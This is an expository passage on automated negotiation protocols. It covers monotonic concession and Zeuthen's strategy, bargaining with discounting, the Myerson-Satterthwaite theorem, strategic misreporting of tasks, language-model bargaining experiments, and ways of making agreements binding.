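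Flexible agents can be exploited here too. An agent that accepts either a utilitarian standard or one that penalises inequality will follow the second if its partner accepts only that one. An owner who benefits from one standard therefore has a reason to build an agent that accepts nothing else. If the other owner does the same with a different standard, the two agents will have no standard in common.

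## Bargaining in rounds: concessions and the risk of conflict

In the 1985 procedure, agents exchange offers only once, so if both hold out, they cannot try again. In 1989, Zlotkin and Rosenschein replaced this single exchange with a series of rounds in which agents can make concessions. Each offer is now a single deal instead of a set of joint moves. The agents are the two postmen who can exchange letters to shorten their walks, and each knows the map and all the letters.

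### The negotiation set and the conflict deal

A deal divides all the letters between the two postmen. If talks fail, each delivers his own letters. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this outcome the conflict deal. It saves no walking, so it is worth 0 to both.

The postmen may offer only deals from the negotiation set. A deal belongs to this set if it gives each postman at least his conflict payoff and is Pareto optimal. Suppose four deals qualify, worth 9/1, 7/4, 5/6 and 2/8 to the two postmen. A deal worth 10/−1 would be excluded because it gives the second postman less than his conflict payoff. A deal worth 4/4 would also be excluded, because 7/4 is better for the first postman and no worse for the second.

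This restriction alone solves the prisoner's dilemma. If conflict means mutual defection, which gives each agent a payoff of 1, then mutual cooperation is the only joint move in the negotiation set. Both agents have to offer it in the first round, so neither can insist on being the only one to defect.

The negotiation set can't be empty if the agents are able to carry out the conflict deal and have finitely many deals to choose from. Either the conflict deal is Pareto optimal itself, or some Pareto optimal deal improves on it. In other settings, the agents may be unable to carry out the deal they use as the standard of comparison. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, describe a husband and wife who each want to drive to work but share one car. If he drops her off first, he drives further than he would alone. When every joint plan costs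 one of them more than driving alone, no plan qualifies for the negotiation set. Zlotkin and Rosenschein allow more agreements by comparing a plan's cost to each person with what reaching the goal is worth to that person.

### Offers that can only concede

Zlotkin and Rosenschein call their procedure the monotonic concession protocol. It has four rules:

- In each round, both agents simultaneously offer a deal from the negotiation set.
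- After the first round, an agent may repeat its last offer or concede, which means offering a deal that is worth less to itself and more to the other agent. It may never demand more than before.
- The agents agree as soon as one of them offers the other at least as much as the other's own current offer would give it. That offer becomes the deal. If both offers pass this test, the one with the larger product of payoffs becomes the deal, and a coin toss settles a tie.
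- If neither agent concedes in a round, the talks end and the agents carry out the conflict deal.

The talks must end, because there are finitely many deals and at least one agent concedes in every round. The protocol still relies on enforcement. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, assume that the agents finish negotiating before they start work and that an outside party can then hold them to the deal.

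### Who should concede

The rules don't determine which agent should give way. For this, Zlotkin and Rosenschein turned to a method from the economist Frederik Zeuthen, which compares how much risk of conflict each agent can tolerate:

risk = (value of own offer − value of the other's offer) / (value of own offer − value of conflict)

The numerator is what the agent loses by accepting the other's offer, and the denominator is what it loses if talks fail. The 1989 paper sets the value of conflict at 0, so its denominator is the value of the agent's own offer. If that value is also 0, the agent has nothing to lose and its risk is 1.

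The formula comes from comparing two choices, accepting the other agent's offer or standing firm. Suppose the first agent offers 9/1 and the second offers 2/8. The first agent can accept 2, or stand firm and hope that the other gives in. If it thinks the other will stand firm with probability *p*, standing firm is worth 9(1 − *p*) on average. This is at least 2 if *p* is at most 7/9, or about 0.78. An agent's risk is therefore the highest chance of failure at which standing firm is still worthwhile.

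An agent following the Zeuthen strategy starts with the deal in the negotiation set that gives the other agent least. It concedes whenever its risk is lower than the other's or equal to it. It then makes the smallest concession that would oblige the other to move next, so its own risk must become at least as high as the other's. In the example with four deals, the talks go like this:

| Round | Agent 1 offers | Agent 2 offers | Agent 1's risk | Agent 2's risk | Next to concede |
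|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 9/1 | 2/8 | 0.78 | 0.88 | Agent 1 |
| **2** | 7/4 | 2/8 | 0.71 | 0.50 | Agent 2 |
| **3** | 7/4 | 5/6 | 0.29 | 0.33 | Agent 1 |
| **4** | 5/6 | 5/6 | | | Agreement |

Agent 1 accepts 5/6 by offering it in the fourth round. Agent 2 had the higher risk after round 3, so it was going to repeat its offer. If agent 1 had refused, it would have got 0 instead of 5.

The deal 5/6 also has the largest product of payoffs, 30, compared with 9, 28 and 16 for the others. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) shows why this happens. With conflict worth 0, agent 1's risk is 1 minus the ratio of its payoff from agent 2's offer to its payoff from its own offer, and likewise for agent 2. Rearranging the comparison of the two risks shows that the agent with the lower risk always has the offer with the smaller product. In the example,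 agent 1 concedes when the products are 9 and 16, agent 2 when they are 28 and 16, and agent 1 again when they are 28 and 30. An agent that offers the deal with the largest product therefore never has to concede to an offer with a smaller one.

John Harsanyi proved this connection between Zeuthen's method and Nash's bargaining solution in 1956. Like Nash's solution, Zeuthen's method doesn't require the agents' payoffs to be in a common unit, since multiplying all of one agent's payoffs by ten doesn't change its risk.

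The bet doesn't fully justify the method, though. Under the bet, agent 1 should stand firm if the chance that agent 2 will do so is below 0.78, but it doesn't determine what that chance is. The bet alone doesn't imply that the agent with the lower limit should yield. Harsanyi derived this by adding two postulates, symmetry between the agents and monotonicity. Endriss points out that the bet also leaves out the case where both agents give in at once and a coin toss decides. Including this case lowers the round 1 limits from 0.78 and 0.88 to 0.64 and 0.78, but it never changes which agent has the lower limit.

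### When both risks are equal

The weak point of the Zeuthen strategy is a tie in risk just before the end of the talks. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example, two postmen each have one letter for the same address. One of them can deliver both letters, so they only have to decide who goes. If the round trip is two kilometres, the two possible deals are worth 2/0 and 0/2. Each postman first proposes that the other should walk, so both have a risk of 1.

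If both postmen follow the strategy, each concedes by offering to do the walking. A coin toss then decides who walks, which saves each of them one kilometre on average. But if one postman knows that the other will concede, he can repeat his first offer and stay at the post office for certain, so the strategy is not an equilibrium. If both reason this way, neither concedes and both walk.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein note that this last step is a game of chicken, and to fix it they have the agents choose at random between conceding and standing firm. Suppose there are only two deals, each worth 6 to one agent and 2 to the other, with the agents' positions reversed between them, and conflict is worth 0 to both. If an agent's opponent concedes with probability *q*, standing firm is worth 6*q* to the agent. Conceding is worth 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*), because if both concede, a coin toss between the two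 deals gives each an average of 4. The two values are equal when *q* is one half, so it is an equilibrium for each agent to concede half the time. But talks then fail a quarter of the time, and each agent expects 3 instead of the 4 it would get if both always conceded.

The repair works even less well for the postmen who share an address. A postman who concedes alone saves nothing, which is no better than conflict, so the same calculation gives each a probability of 0 of conceding, and both make the same trip.

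As in the game of chicken, there are also equilibria in which one agent stands firm and the other yields. These equilibria waste nothing, but the designers would have to settle in advance whose agent yields. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) argue that having several equilibria is less of a problem for programs than for people, because the programs' designers can meet beforehand and choose one. This is plausible for companies writing a common standard, but agreeing beforehand helps less if a designer can later replace its agent with one that follows a different equilibrium.

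### Lotteries as a better repair

Letting the agents offer lotteries avoids the waste. In what Zlotkin and Rosenschein call a mixed deal, the agents agree on a division of the letters and a probability *p*, then carry out the division with probability *p* and swap roles otherwise. They could already end up tossing a coin, but now they can propose any odds in any round.

Suppose again that the agents start from 6/2 and 2/6, so their risks are equal. Agent 2 can concede a little by offering a 10% chance of 6/2 and a 90% chance of 2/6, which is worth 2.4/5.6 on average. The product of these payoffs is 13.4, compared with 12 for agent 1's offer, so agent 2 now has the higher risk and stands firm. Agent 1 has gained little by waiting, and if it also stands firm, it gets nothing. The concessions lead towards an even lottery worth 4/4, which has the largest product.

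Zlotkin and Rosenschein state that the Zeuthen strategy is an equilibrium when the agents can offer mixed deals, and that it gives the two postmen equal expected savings. They also state that some lottery in which one postman carries every letter is always as good as any other deal. This second claim holds only if the postmen care only about how far they walk. If each had to wait at the post office until all the letters were delivered, they might prefer to share the work and finish sooner.

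A simpler way to remove the tie is to go back to one round and change the arbiter. Endriss describes a "one-step protocol", which he credits to Rosenschein and Zlotkin, in which each agent proposes one deal and the proposal with the larger product becomes binding. A coin toss settles ties. An agent's best strategy is to find the deals with the largest product and propose the one it likes best. In the example with four deals, both agents would propose 5/6. In the other example, a coin toss would decide between 6/2 and 2/6. An agent that demanded more would propose a deal with a smaller product and lose to the other agent's proposal.

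This protocol is stable and efficient, so concessions aren't necessary for a good result when everyone knows the payoffs. But the arbiter has to know them too, whereas the arbiter in the 1985 paper needed to know only the offer groups. Endriss still studies concessions because they are closer to how people naturally think of negotiation.

### Conceding to a group

With three or more agents, it isn't obvious what counts as a concession, since an offer that is better for one agent may be worse for another. Endriss compares seven definitions. If a concession has to help only one other agent, an agent can alternate between two offers forever, helping a different agent each time. If it has to help all the others, the negotiation can stall. Suppose three agents each get 3 from their own favourite deal and 1 from each of the other agents' favourites. An agent that switches to another's favourite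 helps that agent but leaves the third at 1, so no concession is possible under this definition.

Zeuthen's method also splits into two. For two agents, comparing risks and comparing products always give the same answer. Endriss has an example with three agents where they don't:

| | Agent 1's offer | Agent 2's offer | Agent 3's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff to agent 1** | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| **Payoff to agent 2** | 9 | 10 | 5 |
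| **Payoff to agent 3** | 9 | 5 | 10 |

If each agent measures its risk against the worst current offer, agent 1 has a risk of 0.2 and the others have 0.5. Agent 1 should then concede, but nothing it could offer instead would raise its own risk or change the others'. The product of the agents' utilities is 810 for agent 1's offer and 400 for each of the others, so under a rule that compares products, agents 2 and 3 should concede instead. Both can do so by accepting a utility of 9. But comparing products can also require an agent to abandon the only offer that everyone would accept. Endriss doubts that this would happen if the agents had started with their favourite deals.

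### When delay is costly

In the monotonic concession protocol, agents concede to avoid the risk that talks will fail, and they lose nothing by taking more rounds. *The Function of Time in Cooperative Negotiations* (Kraus and Wilkenfeld, 1991) builds on the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 work and studies agents that concede because delay leaves them worse off. For example, two agents have to paint a wall. One has the brush and the other has the paint, and each wants to do as little of the painting as possible.

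The two agents take turns proposing how to divide the wall. After each proposal, the other agent accepts, or refuses and makes the next proposal. Earlier offers are not binding, and there is no limit on the number of rounds. An agent's payoff is the share of the wall it doesn't have to paint, and each round of delay multiplies this by a discount factor below 1, such as 0.9.

This game has so many Nash equilibria that they are uninformative, because some of them depend on empty threats. For example, an agent might threaten to refuse anything less than 90%, although it would accept less when offered it. Kraus and Wilkenfeld therefore use subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires each agent's strategy to be a best reply at every stage of the talks, including stages the agents never reach.

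Only one division then remains. Let *v* be the payoff of the agent whose turn it is to propose. If the other agent refuses, it becomes the proposer in the next round and gets *v*, which is worth 0.9*v* today. It will therefore accept 0.9*v* now, and the proposer has no reason to offer more. So *v* = 1 − 0.9*v*, which makes *v* about 0.53. The first proposer paints 47% of the wall, the other paints 53%, and they agree in the first round. If the proposer tried to get more, the other agent would refuse, and the proposer would get 0.47 a round later, which is worth 0.43 today.

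An agent that loses less by waiting gets a better deal. If one agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.8, the more patient agent paints 29% of the wall when it proposes first and 36% when the other agent does. To remove the advantage of going first, Kraus and Wilkenfeld suggest tossing a coin in each round to decide who proposes.

Several assumptions produce this immediate agreement. The agents are rational, they know each other's payoffs and how much each loses by delay, somebody enforces the agreement, and all of this is common knowledge. Both agents must also lose something by waiting, since an agent that lost nothing could refuse a fair offer today and ask for more tomorrow. Finally, the agents take turns, so the one responding has already seen the offer, and the two can't both stand firm by accident as they can in the monotonic concession protocol.

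For the calculation above to give a unique result, the agents must also be able to divide the work as finely as they like. In Kraus and Wilkenfeld's example with only three possible agreements, settling at once is still an equilibrium, but a short list of deals can leave open which one the agents settle on. With the deals 9/1, 7/4, 5/6 and 2/8 and a discount factor of 0.9, any of the four can be the immediate agreement. Suppose both agents expect 9/1. Agent 2 accepts it, because getting 1 in the next round is worth only 0.9 today. If agent 2 refused and proposed 7/4, agent 1 would turn that down, since it could get 9 a round later, worth 8.1. Waiting one round loses each agent less than the difference between any two deals, so discounting gives the agents a reason to settle quickly but doesn't determine which deal they settle on.

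Agents may also be able to leave the talks. The agent with the paint could buy its own brush, for example, or cover the wall with wallpaper. Kraus and Wilkenfeld find that such an alternative can change how the agents divide the work, but they still agree at once if there are always enough divisions that both prefer to leaving. Under similar conditions, they agree at once even if one agent gains from delay, as when it keeps using a shared resource until the talks end. The other agent's threat to leave gives it a reason to settle early.

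The assumption of full information is harder to do without. To make an offer that the other agent will only just accept, an agent has to know how patient the other is and what the other would gain by leaving. In the monotonic concession protocol, an agent similarly has to know both agents' payoffs to identify the negotiation set or compare risks. Postmen who can't see each other's letters would have to ask about them, and each might gain by lying about their own.

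## Missed deals when agents do not know each other's payoffs

An agent that has to guess the other's payoffs may ask for too little and give up gains, or ask for too much and lose a deal that both would have liked. Two rational agents with private payoffs can therefore miss deals even when any agreement would be binding.

Economists usually study this problem with a sale. A seller values an object at *c*, a buyer values it at *v*, and each knows only its own value. In the standard example, each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither gives any information about the other. A sale is worthwhile whenever *v* is greater than *c*, which happens half the time.

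### Why an agent shades its offer

Suppose the seller names the lowest price it will accept and, at the same time, the buyer names the highest price it will pay. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise there is no sale and both get 0.

This is close to the 1985 procedure. The joint moves are sales at different prices, and a buyer that names 0.6 offers every sale at 0.6 or less, as monotonic satisfaction requires. The agreement set contains the prices between the two that the agents have named. A fair arbiter would pick one of these at random, so the average price would be the midpoint. Agents that care only about their expected payoffs would therefore name the same prices under either rule.

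Suppose a buyer with a value of 0.8 faces a seller that always names its true cost. If the buyer also names its true value, it buys 80% of the time at an average price of 0.6, so its expected payoff is 0.16. If it names 0.53 instead, it buys only 53% of the time, but the average price falls to 0.4 and its expected payoff rises to 0.21. Naming a price below one's true value, or above one's true cost, is called shading. In this example, shading prevents every sale in which the seller's cost is between 0.53 and 0.8, even though both agents could have gained from those sales. The buyer accepts this loss because it pays less for all its other purchases.

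A buyer that knew the seller's cost would not face this trade-off, because it could offer exactly that cost and buy the object whenever it was worth buying.

### The equilibrium of the uniform sale

The seller has the same reason to shade upwards, and each agent has to allow for the other's shading. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, report an equilibrium that the economists Chatterjee and Samuelson found for this game:

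- The seller names ⅔*c* + ¼.
- The buyer names ⅔*v* + 1/12.

We can check the buyer's side. The seller's prices are spread evenly from ¼ to 11/12. A buyer that names a price *b* in this range buys with probability 3/2 × (*b* − ¼) and, when it buys, pays ¾*b* + 1/16 on average. Its expected payoff is the probability of buying times the difference between *v* and this average price, which is highest when *b* = ⅔*v* + 1/12. The seller's side works in the same way.

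The buyer's price reaches the seller's only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least ¼. For example, if *v* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.3, the buyer names 0.62, the seller names 0.45, and they trade at 0.53. If *v* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.4, the buyer names 0.48, the seller names 0.52, and they don't trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have left both better off.

The agents trade in 9/32 of encounters, or 28%, so they miss 44% of the worthwhile sales. The missed sales are the ones with the least to gain, so the agents still realise 84% of the possible gain. Their expected total gain is 9/64, compared with 1/6 if every worthwhile sale took place.

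Other equilibria of the same game are worse. In one, both agents hold out, as they can in Nash's demand game. The seller always names 1 and the buyer always names 0, so they never trade. In another, the agents treat ½ as the only possible price, and each accepts whenever it would gain. They then trade in a quarter of encounters and realise 75% of the possible gain.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

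Perhaps a better procedure would rescue the missing sales, for example one with more rounds, a mediator or a different pricing rule. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no procedure can rescue all of them. Their theorem covers a single buyer and a single seller of one object, under these conditions:

- Each agent knows its own number, and knows only the probabilities of the other's. The two numbers are independent.
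- Each number can fall anywhere within its range, and the two ranges overlap. It is therefore uncertain whether a sale is worthwhile.
- An agent that knows its own number can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
- Nobody outside the sale contributes money.
- The agents care about expected payoffs, and money is worth the same to them whether or not they have the object.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the agents trade if and only if the buyer's value is higher. For the uniform sale, Myerson and Satterthwaite also prove that no equilibrium of any such procedure has a higher expected total gain than the one Chatterjee and Samuelson found, so the agents can achieve at most 84%.

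A result called the revelation principle makes it easier to prove a claim about every possible procedure. For any equilibrium of any procedure, we could replace the procedure with a mediator to whom both agents privately report their numbers. The mediator works out what agents with those numbers would have done in the equilibrium and puts the result into effect. If an agent could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by acting differently in the original procedure, so the agents' original behavior would not have been an equilibrium. We therefore only need to study procedures in which honest reporting is an equilibrium.

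Suppose the mediator orders a sale whenever the reported value is higher than the reported cost. The buyer is tempted to understate its value if that would lower its price. To prevent this, the mediator can charge the buyer the seller's reported cost, which the buyer's report can't change. For the same reason, it can pay the seller the buyer's reported value. Both agents then report honestly, and every worthwhile sale takes place. But the seller receives *v* and the buyer pays only *c*, so the mediator must supply the difference. In the uniform sale, this costs it 1/6 per encounter on average, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other payment scheme can achieve the same result more cheaply.

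Without a subsidy, the agents have to give up some worthwhile sales. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in any equilibrium of the uniform sale, under any procedure, the average gain (value minus cost) from the sales that take place must be at least ½. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average would be only ⅓. Leaving out sales with a gain below ¼ raises it to exactly ½.

The same problem arises outside sales. *Bargaining Mechanisms for One-Way Games* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and Van Hentenryck, 2015) studies games in which one agent's payoff depends only on its own move, while the other's depends on both moves. A steel mill that pollutes a laundry is an example. If the laundry knows the mill's payoffs, it can work out the smallest payment that would persuade the mill to pollute less, and a binding offer of that payment can produce the best joint move. Abeliuk and colleagues prove that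 when payoffs are private, no procedure can guarantee the best joint move in all such games under conditions like those above. Their proof treats a sale as one of these games, with the seller choosing whether to keep the object or give it up.

### Ways around the theorem

An outside subsidy would work, but in the uniform sale it would have to be at least 1/6 per encounter, as much as the entire expected gain from trade. The additional sales would be worth only about 0.026. The traders would receive the subsidy, so it wouldn't be wasted, but somebody would need a reason to pay it. A broker who controls the exchange and wants to make a profit would make matters worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that such a broker earns most by allowing a sale only when the value exceeds the cost by at least ½. The agents would then trade in one encounter out of eight and lose half of the possible gain.

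The agents don't need a subsidy if they know that a sale is worthwhile. If the buyer's value is always above 0.6 and the seller's cost is always below 0.4, a fixed price of 0.5 produces every sale, and neither agent has to reveal anything. A fixed price can also work when the agents are unsure whether there is a gain, if only a few costs and values are possible. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's cost is 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is 0 or 3, and the agents trade at a price of 2 if both are willing. If there is even a small chance of every number in between, the theorem rules out perfect efficiency, but the same price still produces nearly all the worthwhile sales when that chance is small enough.

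Deals can also be missed because agents have the right to refuse. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention an earlier procedure by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet that is efficient and needs no subsidy, but some agents expect to lose from it once they know how much they value the item. Two agents that signed up before learning their valuations could still both expect to gain. Designers can commit their agents this early when they choose a protocol for many future sales, as long as the agents can't later withdraw from a sale that looks unfavourable.

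Economists have also found exceptions by changing the theorem's other assumptions. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) let the value of money depend on what else an agent has, and show that efficient trade is then possible if private information doesn't affect the agents' utility too strongly. The paper also cites results showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. In a large market, an agent has less to gain from shading because its own price rarely affects what it pays.

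Agents would not have this problem if they could prove their private numbers to each other. But if a buyer unconditionally proves that its value is 0.8, the seller can demand almost 0.8. It is safer for each agent to reveal its number only if the other does the same and both are bound to trade at the midpoint of the true numbers. Every worthwhile sale then takes place without a subsidy, so the agents realise all of the possible gain. With unverified claims, the same midpoint rule realises at most 84% of it.

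Even so, some agents would rather keep their numbers private. A buyer with a value of 1 expects 0.25 from conditional disclosure and 0.28 from the equilibrium with shading, where it can hide how much it wants the object. By the same calculation, every buyer with a value above about 0.85 and every seller with a cost below about 0.15 prefers the equilibrium with shading. Refusing to disclose might not help them, though, because the other agent could infer that they are eager to trade and bargain harder.

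### Hidden letters and decoys

The two postmen face a similar problem when each must declare his letters before they divide the work. Zlotkin and Rosenschein suppose the postmen then agree on the deal with the largest product of declared savings. They consider three kinds of lie. A postman can hide a letter, claim a phantom letter that he couldn't produce, or claim a decoy letter that doesn't exist yet but that he could write if his colleague asked for it.

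A postman can gain by hiding a letter if a deal is a fixed division of the letters. Suppose two postmen both have letters for the same two houses, which are one and two kilometres from the post office on separate roads. Each would walk six kilometres alone. If both are honest, one is chosen at random to visit the near house and saves four kilometres, while the other visits the far house and saves two, so each saves three on average. Suppose instead that the first postman hides his letter for the near house. He then appears to need only the four-kilometre round trip to the far house, so a deal that sends him there would appear to save him nothing. The deal with the largest product of apparent savings therefore sends him to the near house, where he also delivers the hidden letter and is certain to save four kilometres.

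The same lie fails if the postmen use what Zlotkin and Rosenschein call an all-or-nothing deal, in which a lottery decides who delivers everything. Two honest postmen would toss a fair coin and save three kilometres each on average. The liar has to do the round only one time in three, but when his colleague does it, he still has to walk two kilometres to deliver the hidden letter, so he saves only 2.67 kilometres on average.

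A postman can gain from a decoy letter even with all-or-nothing deals. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, the first postman would walk six kilometres alone, the second would walk four, and one round delivering all the letters takes seven. If both are honest, they save three kilometres between them, or 1.5 each. Suppose the first postman claims an extra letter for a house on his own route that would add two kilometres to the joint round. The joint saving then appears to be only one kilometre, so the lottery for who walks the round is set to give each an apparent saving of half a kilometre. But the first postman skips the decoy if he has to do the round, so he really saves 1.72 kilometres on average, while the second saves 0.5. Their total saving falls because the second postman sometimes walks two extra kilometres to deliver the decoy.

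Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that even if an agent knows only that its own tasks cost more than the other agent's, it can lie by constructing a decoy that may help it and never hurts it.

Whether lying pays depends on the kinds of deal that the agents can make and on how the costs of their tasks combine. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three cases, each a special case of the one before:

- **Subadditive costs:** Doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately. This holds for postmen on any road network.
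- **Concave costs:** An extra task never adds more to a set of tasks than to a smaller set contained in it. This holds for postmen if the roads form no loops.
- **Modular costs:** Two sets of tasks together cost the sum of their separate costs, minus the cost of the tasks they share. This holds if every house has its own road from the post office.

The table lists the lies that can benefit an agent in each case, assuming a heavy penalty for an agent caught claiming a phantom task.

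| | Subadditive | Concave | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed division of tasks** | hidden, phantom, decoy | hidden, phantom, decoy | hidden |
| **Lottery over any division** | hidden, decoy | hidden | hidden |
| **All-or-nothing lottery** | decoy | none | none |

In the decoy example, the roads form loops and the costs are not concave. The extra letter adds nothing to the first postman's own route but adds two kilometres to the longer joint round. If the costs were concave and the agents used all-or-nothing deals, neither could gain by lying to an honest partner. They would lose nothing by using only these deals, because there is always an all-or-nothing deal as good as any other deal.

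Concave costs and all-or-nothing deals thus lead the postmen to be honest and reach an efficient deal without a subsidy. This is consistent with the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem because the postmen know that pooling their letters can't make the total walk longer, and the joint round is equally long whoever does it. They only have to divide the savings, whereas the agents in the uniform sale must also find out whether there is anything to gain.

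### Language models with private values

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, tested people and language models in a trading game. Each of three players started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had their own value for every other colour, between $0.10 and $1.00. The players took turns proposing trades, such as three blue chips for four green ones, for a total of nine proposals. They could see one another's chips and earlier proposals but not values.

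The researchers ran the game with 216 people, who earned real money, and then repeated it from the same starting positions with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also wrote Bayesian agents that tracked the probability of each possible set of values, ruled some out after every acceptance or refusal, and proposed the trade with the highest expected payoff for themselves.

Qian and colleagues compared each group's total gain with the most it could have gained if all the values had been known and nobody had lost by trading. The Bayesian agents reached 74–80% of this limit, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o reached 54–69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42–45%. These percentages don't measure how many worthwhile trades the players missed. In the uniform sale, for example, agents miss 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the possible gain.

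The Bayesian agents shaded heavily. They usually asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused. Shading did less harm here than in a single exchange of prices, because the agents could use what they learned from refusals in later proposals. The language models did almost the opposite. They sometimes offered as many as five chips for one, and some of their proposals would have left them worse off. The other models usually accepted. GPT-4o also tended to trade early and then lack the chips for a better trade later.

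So most of the models' losses were not the kind that the theory of shading predicts. Prompting the models to draft several proposals and choose among them did not help much. All the players in a group were of the same type, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a generous model would lose to a tough bargainer. The models are also old, and newer ones may bargain differently.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measured missed deals directly, using pairs of language models that bargained over supply contracts with private information. The pairs failed to agree in 1.6% of negotiations when the buyer made the first offer and in 0.6% when the seller did. They realised about 95% of the possible gain before counting the cost of delay, but about 66% after counting it, because they took three rounds on average. When the buyer made the first offer, a Bayesian benchmark reached agreement in the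 first round and lost none of the possible gain.

These low failure rates don't show that language models can escape the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem. The benchmark always reached agreement and, apart from delay, always realised the whole gain, which suggests that a contract was certain to be worthwhile in every negotiation and the models only had to divide the gain. Their largest losses came from taking too long to agree.

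## Ways to make a promise binding

Rosenschein and Genesereth assume that agents will carry out any deal they make, but don't specify what makes the agents do so. A court could collect payments from agents that break the deal, or a third party could make all the agents' moves for them. Agents that are programs could also show each other their code. These methods require different things from the agents' environment, and some can fail even when enforcement is perfect.

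The prisoner's dilemma below has smaller payoffs than the 1985 version. Tewolde and colleagues used it in their experiments with language models.

| | Column plays c | Column plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays c** | 2/2 | 0/3 |
| **Row plays d** | 3/0 | 1/1 |

Whatever the other agent does, an agent gains 1 by defecting and costs the other 2.

### Paying for defection

Suppose both agents sign a contract under which an agent that defects pays the other 2. The payoffs become:

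| | Column plays c | Column plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays c** | 2/2 | 2/1 |
| **Row plays d** | 1/2 | 1/1 |

If both defect, the two payments cancel out. An agent now gets 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, whatever the other does, so c strictly dominates d. Both agents therefore cooperate, and neither has to make a payment.

Any payment above 1 would be enough, since an agent gains 1 by defecting. A larger payment can make up for weak enforcement. If a court collects only one payment in four, a payment of 2 costs a defector 0.5 on average, which is too little to deter it, but a payment of 5 costs it 1.25. This works only up to the amount the agent can pay.

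Rewards have the same effect. If each agent has to pay the other a reward of 2 for cooperating, the rewards cancel when both cooperate, and the payoffs are the same as in the second table. Tewolde and colleagues use a large reward of this kind to prove more generally that whenever some joint move is better for every agent than an equilibrium of the original game, some contract lets rational agents reach that move.

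A contract changes only the agents' payoffs and leaves them free to defect, whereas a deal in the 1985 model fixes their moves. The contract's enforcer therefore doesn't have to control the agents, but it must observe what they did and be able to transfer payoffs between them. In *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations*, Goranko and Turrini (2018) note that such transfers are impossible in the original prisoner's dilemma story, because one prisoner cannot serve the other's sentence.

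Signing a contract is safe, like making a binding offer, because the contract takes effect only if both agents sign. But if each agent is certain the other will refuse, neither has a reason to sign, just as both agents can hold out in the offer game.

### Letting a mediator move

A mediator is a third party that makes moves for the agents that delegate to it. It announces its whole plan in advance, and agents may still choose to move for themselves. Suppose the mediator plays c for both agents if both delegate, and plays d for an agent that delegates alone:

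| | Column plays c | Column plays d | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays c** | 2/2 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| **Row plays d** | 3/0 | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| **Row delegates** | 3/0 | 1/1 | 2/2 |

If the column agent moves for itself, delegating gives the row agent the same payoff as defecting. If the column agent delegates, the row agent gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. Delegating therefore weakly dominates defecting (d) and strictly dominates cooperating (c). In the 1985 procedure's terms, an agent that delegates offers only c|c, with d as its backup move.

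The mediator must defect for an agent that delegates alone. If it cooperated instead, the other agent could defect and get a payoff of 3, so delegating would be no safer than playing c.

The mediator doesn't need to transfer payoffs, so it could help the two prisoners. However, the agents have to give up control of their moves, because an agent that could take its move back after seeing that the other had delegated would defect.

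Some games also limit what a mediator can achieve. In the trust game that Tewolde and colleagues use, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. If the other player shares, the investor gets 10 from investing and 6 from holding back. If the other player doesn't share, the investor gets 0 from investing and 4 from holding back. The mediator sees only how many players have delegated. If the investor delegates alone, the mediator has to invest or hold back without knowing whether the other player will share, and either choice can leave the investor with less than the alternative would have. Delegating therefore can't be weakly dominant, though it can still be an equilibrium.

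### Programs that read each other's code

Two programs could do without a mediator if each could read the other's code before moving. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this possibility in 2004. The simplest program that cooperates has two rules:

- If the other program's text is identical to this one, play c.
- Otherwise, play d.

If both agents submit this program, both play c and get 2. An agent that submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other agent's program then defects. It is therefore an equilibrium for both agents to submit the program, although cooperating is still a dominated move in the underlying game.

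Comparing the programs' texts is very fragile. If one programmer adds a comment or renames a variable, both programs defect, even though they otherwise behave identically. Two teams that independently had the same idea would almost certainly write different texts, so they would have to agree on the exact wording beforehand.

A program could instead simulate the other and copy its move. This would recognise a cooperative program however it was written, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld proposed that the program cooperate immediately with a small probability, say 10%, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its move. Two such programs eventually reach a simulation that cooperates immediately, and every level above it copies that move, so both play c. Against this program, one that always defects gets 3 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, for an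 average of 1.2, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

An agent must run the same code that it shows. Otherwise, it could show the other agent a cooperative program and then run one that defects. So these agents still depend on something outside them, such as a computer that both trust to run the submitted programs unchanged. Even then, they may fail to cooperate, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

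### Promises that one agent makes alone

A payment contract needs both agents' signatures, because an agent that binds itself alone can be exploited. If only the row agent promises to pay 2 whenever it defects, c becomes its dominant move. The column agent, which has promised nothing, then defects and gets 3, while the row agent gets 0.

An agent does better to promise a reward for the other's cooperation. Goranko and Turrini show how two promises of this kind can lead to cooperation. Their example has other payoffs, but the steps also work here:

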